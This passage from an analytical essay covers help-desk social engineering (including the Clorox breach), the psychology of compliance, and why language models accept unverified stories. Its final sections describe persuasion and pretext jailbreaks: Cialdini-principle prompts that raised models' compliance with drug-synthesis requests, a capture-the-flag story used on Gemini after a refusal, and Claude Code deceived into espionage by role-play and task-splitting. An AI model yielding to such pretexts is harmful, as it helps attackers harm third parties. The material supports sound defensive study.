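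The rule also treats each call as separate, but an attacker can call again. Suppose each attempt succeeds only 2% of the time, so that any single worker seems very hard to fool. If attempts are free and independent, an attacker who makes 50 of them has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of failing every time, and so about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A supervisor who reviewed any one of the failed attempts would see only that the worker had handled it correctly.

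Whether the same arithmetic applies to checks depends on why some fraudsters pass. If 5% pass because they have stolen the right document, calling back doesn't help the other 95%. But if 5% pass because one worker in twenty is lenient, a fraudster who keeps calling has a better than even chance of passing within 14 calls.

Each attempt still takes effort, however. Herley points out in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that attackers also have false positives, people they spend effort on but gain nothing from. As worthwhile victims become rarer, the share that an attacker can profitably pursue drops dramatically. At a success rate of 2%, an attacker who stands to gain 1,000 should give up if each attempt costs more than 20, while one who stands to gain 100,000 can spend up to 2,000 per attempt. Costs therefore discourage persistence mainly when the potential gain is small.

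The number of dishonest requesters also depends on how carefully assistants check. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models people who pass themselves off as members of another group and finds that the amount of mimicry and the effort put into detecting it depend on each other. If detection is moderately accurate, there may be little mimicry even when the stakes are very high. By this reasoning, a check is worth more than the +27 in the table, because it also deters some fraudsters from calling. A company that gets few fraudulent calls therefore can't conclude that the check is unnecessary, since the check may be why there are few.

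### The argument for evidence from outside the conversation

The case for checking high-stakes requests has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Assistants read unclear requests charitably.
2. Dishonest requesters can cheaply make requests that fit the charitable reading.
3. The conversation alone cannot separate honest from dishonest requesters well enough for high-stakes decisions.
4. High-stakes help therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation.

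There is good evidence that people interpret each other charitably. Besides the work on conversation, the meta-analysis *Accuracy of deception judgments* found that people regard those they are interacting with as honest. Training staff or a model to be more suspicious does not by itself give them any information about who is lying. It only makes them more likely to refuse, including when they should help. Anthropic also wants to avoid this over-refusal, and tells Claude not to judge a request harmful by its superficial features.

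Charitable interpretation explains only some of the failures in AI models. Uppaal and colleagues asked each model what kind of response was appropriate for the ambiguous prompts it had answered unsafely, without showing it those answers. Some models mostly chose an unrestricted answer, so they had apparently missed the risk. Others, notably OpenAI's GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, although they had given unsafe detail when responding to the same prompts. Reading requests more suspiciously would not help a model that already recognises the risk but fails to act on it.

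Dishonest requesters can fit the charitable reading of an ambiguous request with little effort, almost by definition, because honest people make the same request in the same words. This is less obvious for longer exchanges, in which a liar has to keep a story consistent. *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that liars keep their stories simple and avoid incriminating information, since every detail could give an investigator a lead. An ambiguous request suits this strategy well, because the listener supplies most of the story. The premise is weakest where an honest requester would naturally offer something the assistant can look up, such as an order number, that a dishonest one would first have to steal.

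The claim that conversation cannot separate the two groups is the most contested. Research gives little support to the natural objection that liars hesitate, contradict themselves or sound rehearsed, and that an experienced worker notices. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* summarises earlier reviews as finding that cues to deception are faint at best, that people typically detect lies at just above chance, and that even combined cues cannot raise the detection rate above 70%. It adds that the cues are probably weaker than the reviews suggest, because studies that found an effect were more likely to be published.

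Even 70% accuracy would not be enough. Among the 100,000 callers in the example, a worker who judged honest and dishonest callers correctly 70% of the time would rightly suspect 70 of the 100 fraudsters but wrongly suspect 29,970 honest people. Axelsson (1999) likewise argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate limits software that watches for computer break-ins, because attacks are rare. The worker could not rely on callers who seemed honest either, because a confused caller who passed this judgement would still have about a 0.13% chance of being a fraudster, more than twice the high-stakes threshold.

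False alarms would also affect some honest callers more than others. According to *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59). This complicates the idea that confusion disarms suspicion, because a worker who is looking for liars may find a muddled caller more suspicious, honest or not. *Accuracy of deception judgments* adds that people appear deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, as a real customer locked out of their savings would be.

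Some interview methods are better at detecting lies. *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* describes the Strategic Use of Evidence, in which the interviewer lets a suspect give an account before revealing what the police already know. Liars then contradict the evidence more often than truth-tellers do. The method works because the interviewer holds evidence that the suspect does not control. Other methods in the article rely on what people say and how they say it, and trained observers who attend to the right cues perform well above chance. But these methods were designed for investigative interviews, and a two-minute request gives the assistant much less information.

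AI models have been inconsistent in deciding whether to help with ambiguous requests, though they might in principle read conversations better than people do. Uppaal and colleagues gave 20 models sets of ambiguous prompts, with each set containing five wordings of the same request. On average, a model answered all five safely in only 53% of the sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In another 25%, the wording determined whether the answer was safe. An attacker who is refused can rephrase the request, so the sets with mixed answers are nearly as useful to them as the sets answered unsafely throughout.

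The exact percentages are uncertain because the prompts were artificial single messages and another model graded the answers. That model's harm scores differed most from human raters' scores on the ambiguous prompts. But the experiment held meaning constant, so evidence about the requester can't explain any difference in results between wordings.

### Patterns across conversations

A better objection is that an assistant need not judge each conversation in isolation. Fifty attempts on one account look suspicious together, even if each looks innocent by itself. Anthropic says it can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal, and gives this as a reason for Claude to follow the company's more specific guidelines. A bank can likewise count how many people have tried to reset the same customer's password this week.

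This objection is correct, but it mainly changes what counts as evidence rather than the conclusion. The requester does not control the record of other conversations, and checking it requires nothing from honest callers. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the company demands stronger proof after three failed attempts on an account, the attacker's chance of success on that account falls from 64% to about 6%.

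An attacker who does not care which account they get can make one attempt on each of 50 accounts and have a 64% chance of getting into at least one, without any account showing more than one failed call. The company would have to notice something that the calls share, such as a telephone number or wording, and an attacker can vary both. Patterns also reveal little about a first attempt, so they cannot replace a check where one success would do serious harm.

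### Limiting the harm instead

An assistant asked for information often has options between giving it and withholding it, though the conclusion assumes it must do one or the other. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse requests with apparent bad intent, fully answered one wording of a dangerous technical question and refused another that asked for exactly the same information. OpenAI therefore changed the training reward to the product of two scores, one for safety and one for helpfulness, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is. The model can also earn a good score by offering a safe alternative. In a comparison designed so that only the safety training method differed, the new method made answers to ambiguous prompts safer and left safety on openly malicious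 ones about the same.

This approach makes q less important by reducing L, since a dishonest requester gains little from a safe answer. However, a general answer can still be unsafe. Uppaal and colleagues found that when models answered an ambiguous request in general terms but stayed on the risky topic, the grader judged 58% of the answers unsafe, slightly more than when models answered directly. When models first turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that in detail, the grader judged 19% unsafe.

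An AI agent that controls accounts has fewer options of this kind. A general explanation of how password resets work is harmless but doesn't help the locked-out customer, while an actual reset gives full access to whoever asked for it. The operator can reduce L by limiting what the reset allows or delaying its effects. If a waiting period let the bank recover 99% of a fraudulent payment, the expected loss in the example would fall from 100,000 to 1,000, and the threshold for helping without a check would rise from 0.05% to 4.8%. If an action is immediate and irreversible, the agent needs outside evidence or has to refuse.

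## Why helpful people comply

A stranger can sometimes get past a help desk with hardly any story, because the worker helps nearly everyone who calls. This norm of helpfulness has several sources. Most people find it rude to refuse, and they believe what they hear until something makes them doubt it. Employers also often reward workers for short calls and satisfied callers.

These sources need different remedies. A worker who finds refusal awkward may need an easier way to refuse, and one who never thought of fraud may need a reminder. Neither remedy will help much if a worker doubts the caller but stands to lose a bonus if the call runs long.

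### The awkwardness of saying no

The psychologist Vanessa Bohns studies how well people predict whether others will do what they ask. Participants in this research have made various requests of more than 14,000 strangers. *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (Bohns, 2016) reports that participants underestimated compliance by 48% on average, because they failed to appreciate how awkward it is to say no. *If you need help, just ask* (2008) found errors of up to 50% for direct requests for help. Researchers could also produce the error by assigning people the role of help seeker or potential helper.

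A security manager who wonders whether a stranger could talk the help desk into a password reset may imagine the call from the stranger's side and so expect more refusals than would occur. An attacker can find out by calling, which takes little effort.

People also agree to things they should not do. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why “Yes” Is More Powerful Than “No”* describes an experiment in which strangers asked to deface a library book were as likely to do it for nothing as for a dollar. The money mainly helped the people asking, who felt more comfortable and predicted the results more accurately. Bohns, Newark and Xu, in *For a dollar, would you…?*, likewise found across five studies that requesters underestimated compliance less when they offered payment.

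*Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* (Schlund, Sommers and Bohns, 2024) tested whether making refusal less awkward, by giving people polite words for it, reduces compliance with an intrusive request. An experimenter asked participants at a university to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take them out of the room and check for some unspecified things. Everyone heard that they could refuse without penalty, and half also heard words for doing so, such as "I'd rather not". The words made people feel somewhat freer to refuse, but the difference in compliance was not statistically significant in either the first or the second study. In the first, with 174 people, 80% of those without the words gave up their phones, compared with 70% of those with them. In the second, with 323 people, the figures were 83% and 78%. A pilot with 38 people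 had shown a much larger difference (95% against 58%).

A company should therefore not expect much from only telling its staff they may say no. Participants in earlier studies of the same request mostly complied but said they would have preferred not to. However, most were students dealing with a university researcher, whom they had some reason to trust. A help-desk worker who doubts a caller has less reason to comply, but is also employed to fulfill callers' requests.

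The pressure to comply is weaker in writing. *Ask in person* found that people are suspicious of email requests from strangers, and that the people asking don't expect this. A phone call probably falls between an email and a visit, since the worker can hear the caller waiting for an answer. That may be one reason attackers who could write to a help desk often call it instead, though these studies did not compare calls with emails.

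### Empty reasons at a photocopier

Politeness explains why people agree reluctantly. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) proposed in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* that people also often agree without much thought, because the request has a familiar form.

In their best-known experiment, an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason, that the experimenter had to make copies, and the rest heard a real one, that the experimenter was in a rush. The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. The share who agreed was:

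| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script when a favour takes little effort, and that the script requires only something that sounds like a reason. When the favour takes more effort, people start to listen, and an empty reason no longer helps.

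A second experiment tested the same idea by mailing a pointless five-question survey to 40 Manhattan doctors and 40 people from the telephone directory. Doctors returned it 55% of the time when the cover letter had a form the researchers thought was familiar, such as a signed request, and 32% of the time when it did not. The other group did the opposite, returning it 20% of the time with the supposedly familiar form and 37% without it. The researchers suggested afterwards that these people were used to different letters, which is possible but also shows how easily the theory can be made to fit an unexpected result.

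The photocopier experiment gives only uncertain support to the popular claim that the word "because" works like magic. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) reports that across both sizes of favour, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one, so a real reason did better than an empty one. The 12.5-point difference between no reason and the empty reason has a standard error of about 11 points, which makes it very uncertain. The famous contrast among small favours is 14 people agreeing instead of 9. Gelman also calculated that the study is too small to establish that the effect depends on the size of the favour, the finding that Langer and colleagues later emphasised.

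Valerie Folkes repeated the experiment with other reasons and reported different results in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). People at copying machines agreed less often when the experimenter's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is hard to dispute but much weaker than the popular version of the claim.

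Later evidence is mixed. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, found only one published direct replication. In it, an empty reason again worked better than none, with a fairly large effect (0.67 standard deviations), but its researchers had excluded 34 of 163 participants. Looser replications produced smaller effects, between about 0.15 and 0.43. Heino and colleagues then ran their own test, sending 280 Finnish students text messages that reminded them to wear an activity monitor. Adding a reason made no detectable difference. But the students had already agreed to wear the monitor, so the test is weak evidence about workers who have yet to decide whether to comply.

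Langer's photocopier experiment suggests that people pay more attention to a request when it takes them more effort, but it does not show that any excuse will get a caller past a help desk. By Langer's measure, a password reset that takes a worker two minutes is a small favour, even if it exposes a whole company. The experiment cannot show whether people would have noticed such a risk, because nobody at the photocopier could harm a third person by agreeing. But a worker who judges requests by the effort they take will give quick ones the least scrutiny, even when they are dangerous.

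### Believing what callers say

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, set out truth-default theory in 2014 to explain why people are so poor at catching lies. According to the theory, people accept what they are told without considering whether it might be false, until something triggers doubt. The trigger may be an obvious motive to lie, a dishonest manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from someone else. Even then, people may go back to believing if they don't find enough evidence of a lie.

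Levine considers this sensible, because most people tell the truth most of the time and constant suspicion would make conversation nearly impossible. The psychologist Chris Street has argued against a fixed default, proposing that people without good clues make an informed guess from context and believe others because people are usually honest. The two theories differ on help desks that receive a great many fraudulent calls, where Street would expect workers to become less trusting. On an ordinary help desk, where nearly every caller is genuine, both predict that the worker will believe an impostor.

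In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), Jan-Willem Bullée and colleagues tested whether warning people about social engineering makes them less likely to comply. They sent 31 people to the offices of 118 university employees to ask for their office keys. Of the employees who had received no warning, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had been warned. Half of the visitors also used a show of authority, which made no significant difference.

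Bullée and colleagues then tested attacks by telephone in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016). Callers told 48 employees that their computers were sending spam and that they could fix this by downloading software from a website the employees had no reason to trust. About 46% of those who had received no warning followed the instructions, compared with 9% of those warned one week earlier and 55% of those warned two weeks earlier.

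The percentages correspond to 12 of 26 people who had no warning, 1 of 11 warned one week earlier and 6 of 11 warned two weeks earlier. The apparent loss of the effect between the first week and the second rests on a difference of five people, and a larger study might find a slower decline. Still, the result fits truth-default theory well. A warning can make people consider deception for a while, but every honest caller afterwards gives them another reason to stop, and on a busy help desk they could stop in much less than two weeks.

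### What the job rewards

Companies commonly judge help desks by how long callers wait, how long calls last, how many problems are solved on the first call and how callers rate the service. All of these improve when a worker skips an identity check. As an invented example, suppose a worker takes 40 calls a day and a proper check adds two minutes to each. Checking everyone takes 80 minutes a day, which is immediately visible in the worker's statistics. If one call in 10,000 is fraudulent, the worker will get about one a year, and it may appear in the statistics as a quick call with a happy customer.

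A rule can become a formality without anyone deciding to drop it. Workers who skip the check have better performance numbers, new colleagues learn the job from them, and supervisors see a team that is doing well. A worker who then insists on the full procedure will seem slow and unfriendly. Politeness adds to the effect, since the worker has to justify the check to an irritated caller who wasn't asked for it last time.

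Outsourcing also means that the worker's employer is no longer the company that suffers most from a mistake. A contract can shift some of the loss back to the contractor, but contracts often limit how much. A lawsuit between the household-products company Clorox and Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, is partly about how much of the loss Cognizant must bear.

### The calls to Clorox's help desk

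Clorox employees who had lost a password usually called the service desk, which Cognizant had operated for about a decade. According to Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit*, Clorox's written procedure required agents to send these callers to MyID, a tool for verifying their identity and resetting their own passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the employee's MyID username and the name of their manager. After a reset, the agent had to email both the employee and the manager. Clorox says Cognizant repeatedly assured it that the service desk was following this procedure.

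Most of what the public knows about the August 11, 2023 cyberattack on Clorox comes from the company's complaint, which is partly redacted and quotes only parts of three recorded calls. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, the caller posed as an employee and asked for a new password for Okta, a service staff use to sign in. When the agent asked the caller to connect to Clorox's private network, the caller replied, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking*. The agent offered to provide one, and reset both passwords without asking anything that would verify the caller's identity.

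The caller then said that multi-factor authentication was not working, and the agent reset that too. This second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, protects an account when someone else has the password. In later calls that day, the caller got both it and the Okta password reset again, and had the agent change the phone number that received the employee's login codes. Clorox says the agent never verified the caller or sent the emails that might have alerted the real employee.

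The attacker used this account to explore the network and pick out a second employee, who worked in IT security. The attacker then called the service desk twice more and got new credentials for that person, whose account had much wider access. Clorox says it noticed the intrusion after three hours, but had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. Shops ran short of its products, and its sales volume fell by 6% over the next six months. Clorox puts its damages at $380 million, including $49 million for repairs and investigation, and also accuses Cognizant of making the recovery worse. Clorox has received $100 million from insurers.

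Cognizant denies that it was responsible. A spokesperson told The Record that Clorox had hired the company for "a narrow scope of help desk services which Cognizant reasonably performed", and that Cognizant did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. The spokesperson also called Clorox's security system inept. That criticism has some force, since the loss of two employees' accounts should not be enough to stop a large manufacturer. But it is not a defense against the allegation that agents ignored the reset procedure, which was part of the help-desk work.

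Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025 for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation (TechRadar, *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*). In March 2026 a California judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*).

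The 2013 contract limited Cognizant's liability, except for gross negligence and some data obligations. The law firm Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* reports that the judge declined to strike the $380 million claim at this stage, when a court asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support the claims. The judge treated password resets as critical security functions. Cognizant might have fared better if the judge had considered them routine administration. The ruling did not decide what happened on the calls or who should pay.

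### Whether anyone persuaded the agent

Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering specialist who is not involved in the case, told Reuters (in a report carried by Insurance Journal) that a fair judgement would require the full transcripts. But if the attackers only had to call and ask, Reynolds said, "that's not social engineering and it is negligence". Clorox also insists in its complaint that no elaborate ploy fooled Cognizant. On this view, the case is an example of missing procedure and offers little evidence about why people comply.

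Clorox has an interest in describing the calls this way, because its claim of gross negligence against Cognizant is stronger if the attacker needed little skill. The published excerpts also leave out most of what was said, so the caller may have done more to win the agent's confidence than the complaint suggests.

Even a very short call of this kind involves a pretext. The caller pretended to be an employee, and the agent would otherwise have had no reason to reset anything. The caller's helplessness was also partly genuine, since an impostor really does lack the password. The reason the caller gave added almost nothing to the request, much like saying you have to make copies when asking to use a photocopier. Both Bohns's research and the first column of the photocopier results show that many people agree to a plain request. An attacker who succeeds by simply asking is relying on the helpfulness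 norm, even without using a persuasion technique.

Reynolds's objection is more convincing as an explanation of why the norm was decisive. If the system blocks a reset until the agent completes a check, even a very friendly agent cannot skip it. The complaint describes agents who could reset passwords and second factors at their own discretion, and who granted every request it recounts. If clever persuasion had been necessary, one might expect at least some hesitation. The consistent results suggest that skipping the check had become normal, although Clorox has not published enough about other calls to prove this.

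A company can have a written procedure that its staff don't follow. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing* (2025), lawyer Marcus Burnside asks whether Cognizant had a way to put Clorox's updated rules into effect, and whether Clorox had a way to check that it had. Clorox held weekly meetings with the help-desk team's managers, but such meetings mostly reveal what managers believe about their staff's calls. A few test calls from people posing as locked-out employees would have shown how the staff handled these requests.

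The written procedure also probably would not have stopped a prepared attacker. An attacker can often find the name of an employee's manager on a professional networking site, and may be able to guess or obtain a username. Asking for these details would have stopped a caller who knew nothing and forced others to do some research. The emails to the employee and the manager might have been more valuable, because they would have informed two people the caller did not control.

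### Help-desk fraud as a routine

Reuters attributed the Clorox attack to Scattered Spider, a loosely organised criminal group, though The Record reported that no group had claimed it. According to Security Boulevard, Scattered Spider has been active since 2022 and its members live in North America and the United Kingdom. The group tends to target one industry at a time. US prosecutors charged five suspected members in November 2024, and British police arrested four people in 2025, but the method does not depend on any particular group.

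The FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom updated their joint advisory on Scattered Spider in July 2025. The advisory describes callers who pose as employees and convince help desks to reset the employee's password and transfer multi-factor authentication to a device the caller controls. The Clorox complaint describes a very similar sequence. In the company's systems, an attacker with both the password and the second factor looks like an employee who has just bought a new phone.

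Other companies have described better-prepared callers than the one in the Clorox complaint. Archie Norman, the chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that the attackers who got into its systems that April had posed as a particular person and had that person's details, rather than simply asking for a new password. A third party was also involved in the entry. The company had estimated that the attack would cost it about £300 million in operating profit.

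*Anatomy of an Attack*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, Unit 42, shows how an attacker can obtain such details. In the case it describes, the attacker wanted employees' wages and impersonated staff to several help desks, including payroll, IT and human resources. The help desks asked security questions. Unit 42 says that attackers in many cases call several times to learn which questions a help desk asks, then collect the answers, often from social media. This attacker got passwords reset and enrolled new devices for multi-factor authentication.

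Calls in which the worker refuses the request still help an attacker who feigns confusion prepare for later ones. The worker probably recorded each refused call as coming from a customer who had forgotten their details, so a company that counts only successful frauds will not notice the attack until a call succeeds.

Once inside the payroll system, the attacker redirected three employees' wages to other bank accounts. The company found out when employees complained that they had not been paid, and investigators traced suspicious changes back several weeks. The victims noticed quickly because a missing payment is hard to overlook. An attacker who had only copied their personal data from the same system could have gone undetected for much longer.

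Unit 42 also reports that 36% of the incidents it handled began with social engineering. That figure includes phishing emails, manipulated search results and fake system messages, so it does not measure how common help-desk fraud is. It also covers only organisations that called in Unit 42, which sells incident response services. No public source counts the fraudulent calls that help desks turn away.

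### Employees who become insiders by mistake

Security researchers treat a help-desk worker fooled by an attacker as a type of insider threat, because the worker has legitimate access. In *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2013), the CERT group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute defined an unintentional insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner with authorised access who, through action or inaction, causes harm or makes serious harm more likely without meaning to. The agents who answered the Clorox calls would fit this definition if the complaint is accurate, even though they never worked for Clorox.

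The definition is useful because it separates intent from damage. A company that looks for insiders with a grudge may watch for people who work strange hours or download unusual amounts of data, but a manipulated worker does neither. To the worker, the reset was routine, and the record is a ticket that the worker opened, solved and closed. Screening staff for loyalty does not help either, because the attacker hopes to reach a loyal and obliging employee.

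CERT's later work on social engineering distinguished attacks that need one deception from attacks that proceed in stages. According to Clorox, the attack on the company had at least two stages. The first employee's account gave the attacker information about whom to impersonate next, and the second gave access worth having. Staff tend to judge the risk of a request by what the account in question can do. An agent may be right that a junior employee's password can't do much damage, but granting the request may still help an attacker find a more valuable account to target.

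An outsider can also manipulate an employee over a longer time through seemingly ordinary conversations, a technique counterintelligence agencies call elicitation. Unlike a help-desk agent, this employee may never receive anything that looks like a request. Both need a way to report a mistake to their employer without being treated as traitors. If the company punishes everyone who was fooled, the next person who realises that a caller deceived them will have a strong reason to keep quiet while there is still time to limit the damage.

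### Unclear permission as cover

An employee can also exploit other people's helpfulness, especially when a permission is unclear. Suppose a manager about to board a flight tells a salesperson to "take whatever you need" to prepare for a client meeting. The salesperson copies the entire customer database and a month later joins a competitor. Both know that the manager meant a few files but didn't say so. If anyone objects, the salesperson can say that the manager approved it.

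In this situation the salesperson may not have lied. The manager gave ambiguous permission, and the salesperson chose the broadest reading of it. Because the manager wants to be helpful and quick, a dishonest employee can encourage such answers by asking at a busy moment, or by asking about the general task instead of the particular files.

A company that investigates afterwards will find it hard to tell this employee from an honest one who misunderstood. Both had authorised access, copied the same files and can point to the manager's words. CERT's distinction between intentional and unintentional insiders gives the dishonest employee a reason to look unintentional. How each behaved before and after the copying is usually more informative. An employee who sincerely thought they had permission has little reason to hide the copy, while one who used the permission as cover may have avoided asking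 what it included.

Ordinary people can exploit such uncertainty too. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang had volunteers choose between two payments for themselves without knowing at first how each choice would affect another participant. They could find out for free by clicking a button. About 44% chose not to, and many then took the higher payment. When volunteers knew the consequences from the start, most gave up a little money to treat the other person fairly. The stakes were a few dollars and no one had a job to lose, but the choice resembles that of an employee who would rather not ask exactly what the manager allowed.

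Managers can prefer uncertainty for the same reason, as Hewlett-Packard's director of ethics apparently did when he said he should not have asked about the pretexting. If a manager asks for results without much discussion of how to get them, the manager can deny having approved the method, and the person instructed can claim to have had approval. Each then has an excuse for obtaining people's records without their consent.

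## Why language models accept unverified stories

Language models, the AI models behind chatbots and most AI agents, help most people who ask and often accept whatever reason they give. They do this even without the pressures human assistants can face, such as losing a bonus or dealing with an irritated caller. Part of this behavior is deliberate, since few people would use an assistant that questioned everything. The rest appears to be a side effect of training.

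### How a model learns to be helpful

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text. In that text, people tend to answer questions, correct mistakes, and give directions to anyone who says they are lost. A model that predicts such text well will therefore tend to continue a request with help, even before it is trained as an assistant. People in the text also treat some requesters better than others, for example by deferring to experts or making exceptions for friends.

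Developers then train the model on human feedback, adjusting it to produce more answers like the ones people rated highly. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, point out that raters reward answers that feel polite, helpful and cooperative, and think this inadvertently teaches models to bend to social pressure as people do. They consider this, together with the patterns in the training text, the most plausible explanation of why persuasion works on models.

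Raters usually can't check a story either. Suppose a user claims to be a nurse and asks how much of a drug would be dangerous. A rater who finds the claim plausible will probably prefer an answer that would help a nurse to one that questions the claim. If the user is lying, the person at risk has no part in the rating, just as an account holder has no part in an impostor's call to the help desk. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a good pretext makes a harmful request resemble the harmless ones the model has learned to answer.

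This explanation is still a hypothesis. Meincke and colleagues tested finished models, so their results cannot show which stage of training matters. A direct test would try the same persuasion on one model before and after feedback training, or on copies trained with feedback from raters who had received different instructions. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) quotes two of the researchers, Lennart Meincke and Dan Shapiro, as saying that a model was more likely to comply when told that a survey of people had said it should, while a survey of AIs had no effect. That fits a model that learned from human text, in which people follow other people, but the researchers gave no figures.

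### An experiment with 126,000 conversations

Meincke and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In each conversation, the researchers asked for help making one of six regulated substances. They used seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the study. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times.

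Another AI model graded each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Partial help named the materials but left out details such as quantities. Persuasion raised compliance, which includes partial help, from 35.3% to 51.3%. The results for each principle were:

| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier, related request came first | 47% | 83% |
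| Unity | The requester was a relative | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof | Other people often ask for similar help | 57% | 76% |
| Authority | The requester was a famous expert | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity | Time seemed to be running out | 54% | 63% |
| Liking | The requester praised the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The requester had put more effort into a favour | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The effect is hard to attribute to one company's training.

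The researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, since persuasion could have no visible effect on a request that a model always refuses. The percentages therefore do not show how often models help with dangerous requests in general. The three models, which the researchers call frontier models, were the smaller, cheaper ones in each company's range, and larger models may respond differently.

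The wording of the prompts also mattered. Compliance with the control prompts alone ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider spread than the 16-point average effect of persuasion. Meincke and colleagues warn that their results are not a general ranking of the seven principles, because the effects depended on how they worded each one. The huge number of conversations came from repeating a small set of prompts, so the results are precise for those prompts but don't show how other wordings would affect compliance.

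Commitment had the largest effect, but the reason is uncertain. In the published example, the control conversation contained only the final request, while the persuasive one also contained the model's full answer to an easier question about a related substance. The model may have continued the pattern of the conversation, without anything like a person's wish to be consistent. The technique is equally useful to an attacker in either case. It is similar to a caller starting with a question anybody might ask and working up to the real request.

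The study is also only indirect evidence about pretexts. In the published example for authority, the model played a student in an imaginary scene, and the prompts differed only in whether a stranger or Marie Curie asked the question. Curie died in 1934, so her name was no evidence that the user was entitled to an answer. Compliance rose anyway, presumably because of what the model associates with famous scientists. A real pretext might work through such associations, or the model might take the story as true. Teaching a model to doubt false claims would help only in the second case.

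Feigned confusion was not one of the seven principles, but the models' reactions to obvious persuasion suggest that it is worth testing. The models sometimes identified flattery in their written reasoning, and Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that when newer models detect a tactic, "compliance rates plummet". The researchers had to make the time pressure less conspicuous before it worked. Someone who only feigns confusion offers no praise or deadline for a model to detect. However, confusion also gives a model no reason to grant a dangerous request, and it may lead the model to give a simpler and safer explanation. The same design could settle the question by comparing confused and fluent versions of each request.

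Models may be getting harder to persuade. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect on an older model, GPT-4o mini, whose compliance rose from 33% to 72%. But some of those requests only asked the model to insult the user, so milder requests could also explain the difference. Meincke and colleagues also infer from the later study that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning, but their design cannot establish this. All three models had reasoning switched on, and the study would have needed to test the same models without it to show what reasoning contributed.

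### Stories that attackers have told

Attackers were lying to models well before the larger study appeared. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes attackers linked to China who asked Google's model Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The attackers then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, a game for practising security skills, and Gemini gave them information they could misuse. They used the same story in many later requests, including some about phishing and exploiting particular software.

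Google says the same questions would have been benign from a real player, so the model could not have determined their purpose from the text. The one clue in the conversation was that the user told the story only after a refusal, but an honest player would probably also respond to a refusal by explaining what the question was for.

A group linked to Iran told Gemini that it was a student finishing a university project, or that it was writing a paper, while it was developing malicious software. This is closer to feigned confusion, because people expect students to need help. The group also exposed its control server's address and an encryption key in a script it asked Gemini to help with, and Google used these to disrupt the campaign.

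A false story can get an AI agent to take actions as well as give advice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the coding agent Claude Code to target roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

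Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, but how the group divided the work may have mattered as much. Its software split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude, which could not see the larger plan. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, so the group needed the story to explain very little. Anthropic does not report how often Claude refused, which makes it difficult to judge how much the story contributed.

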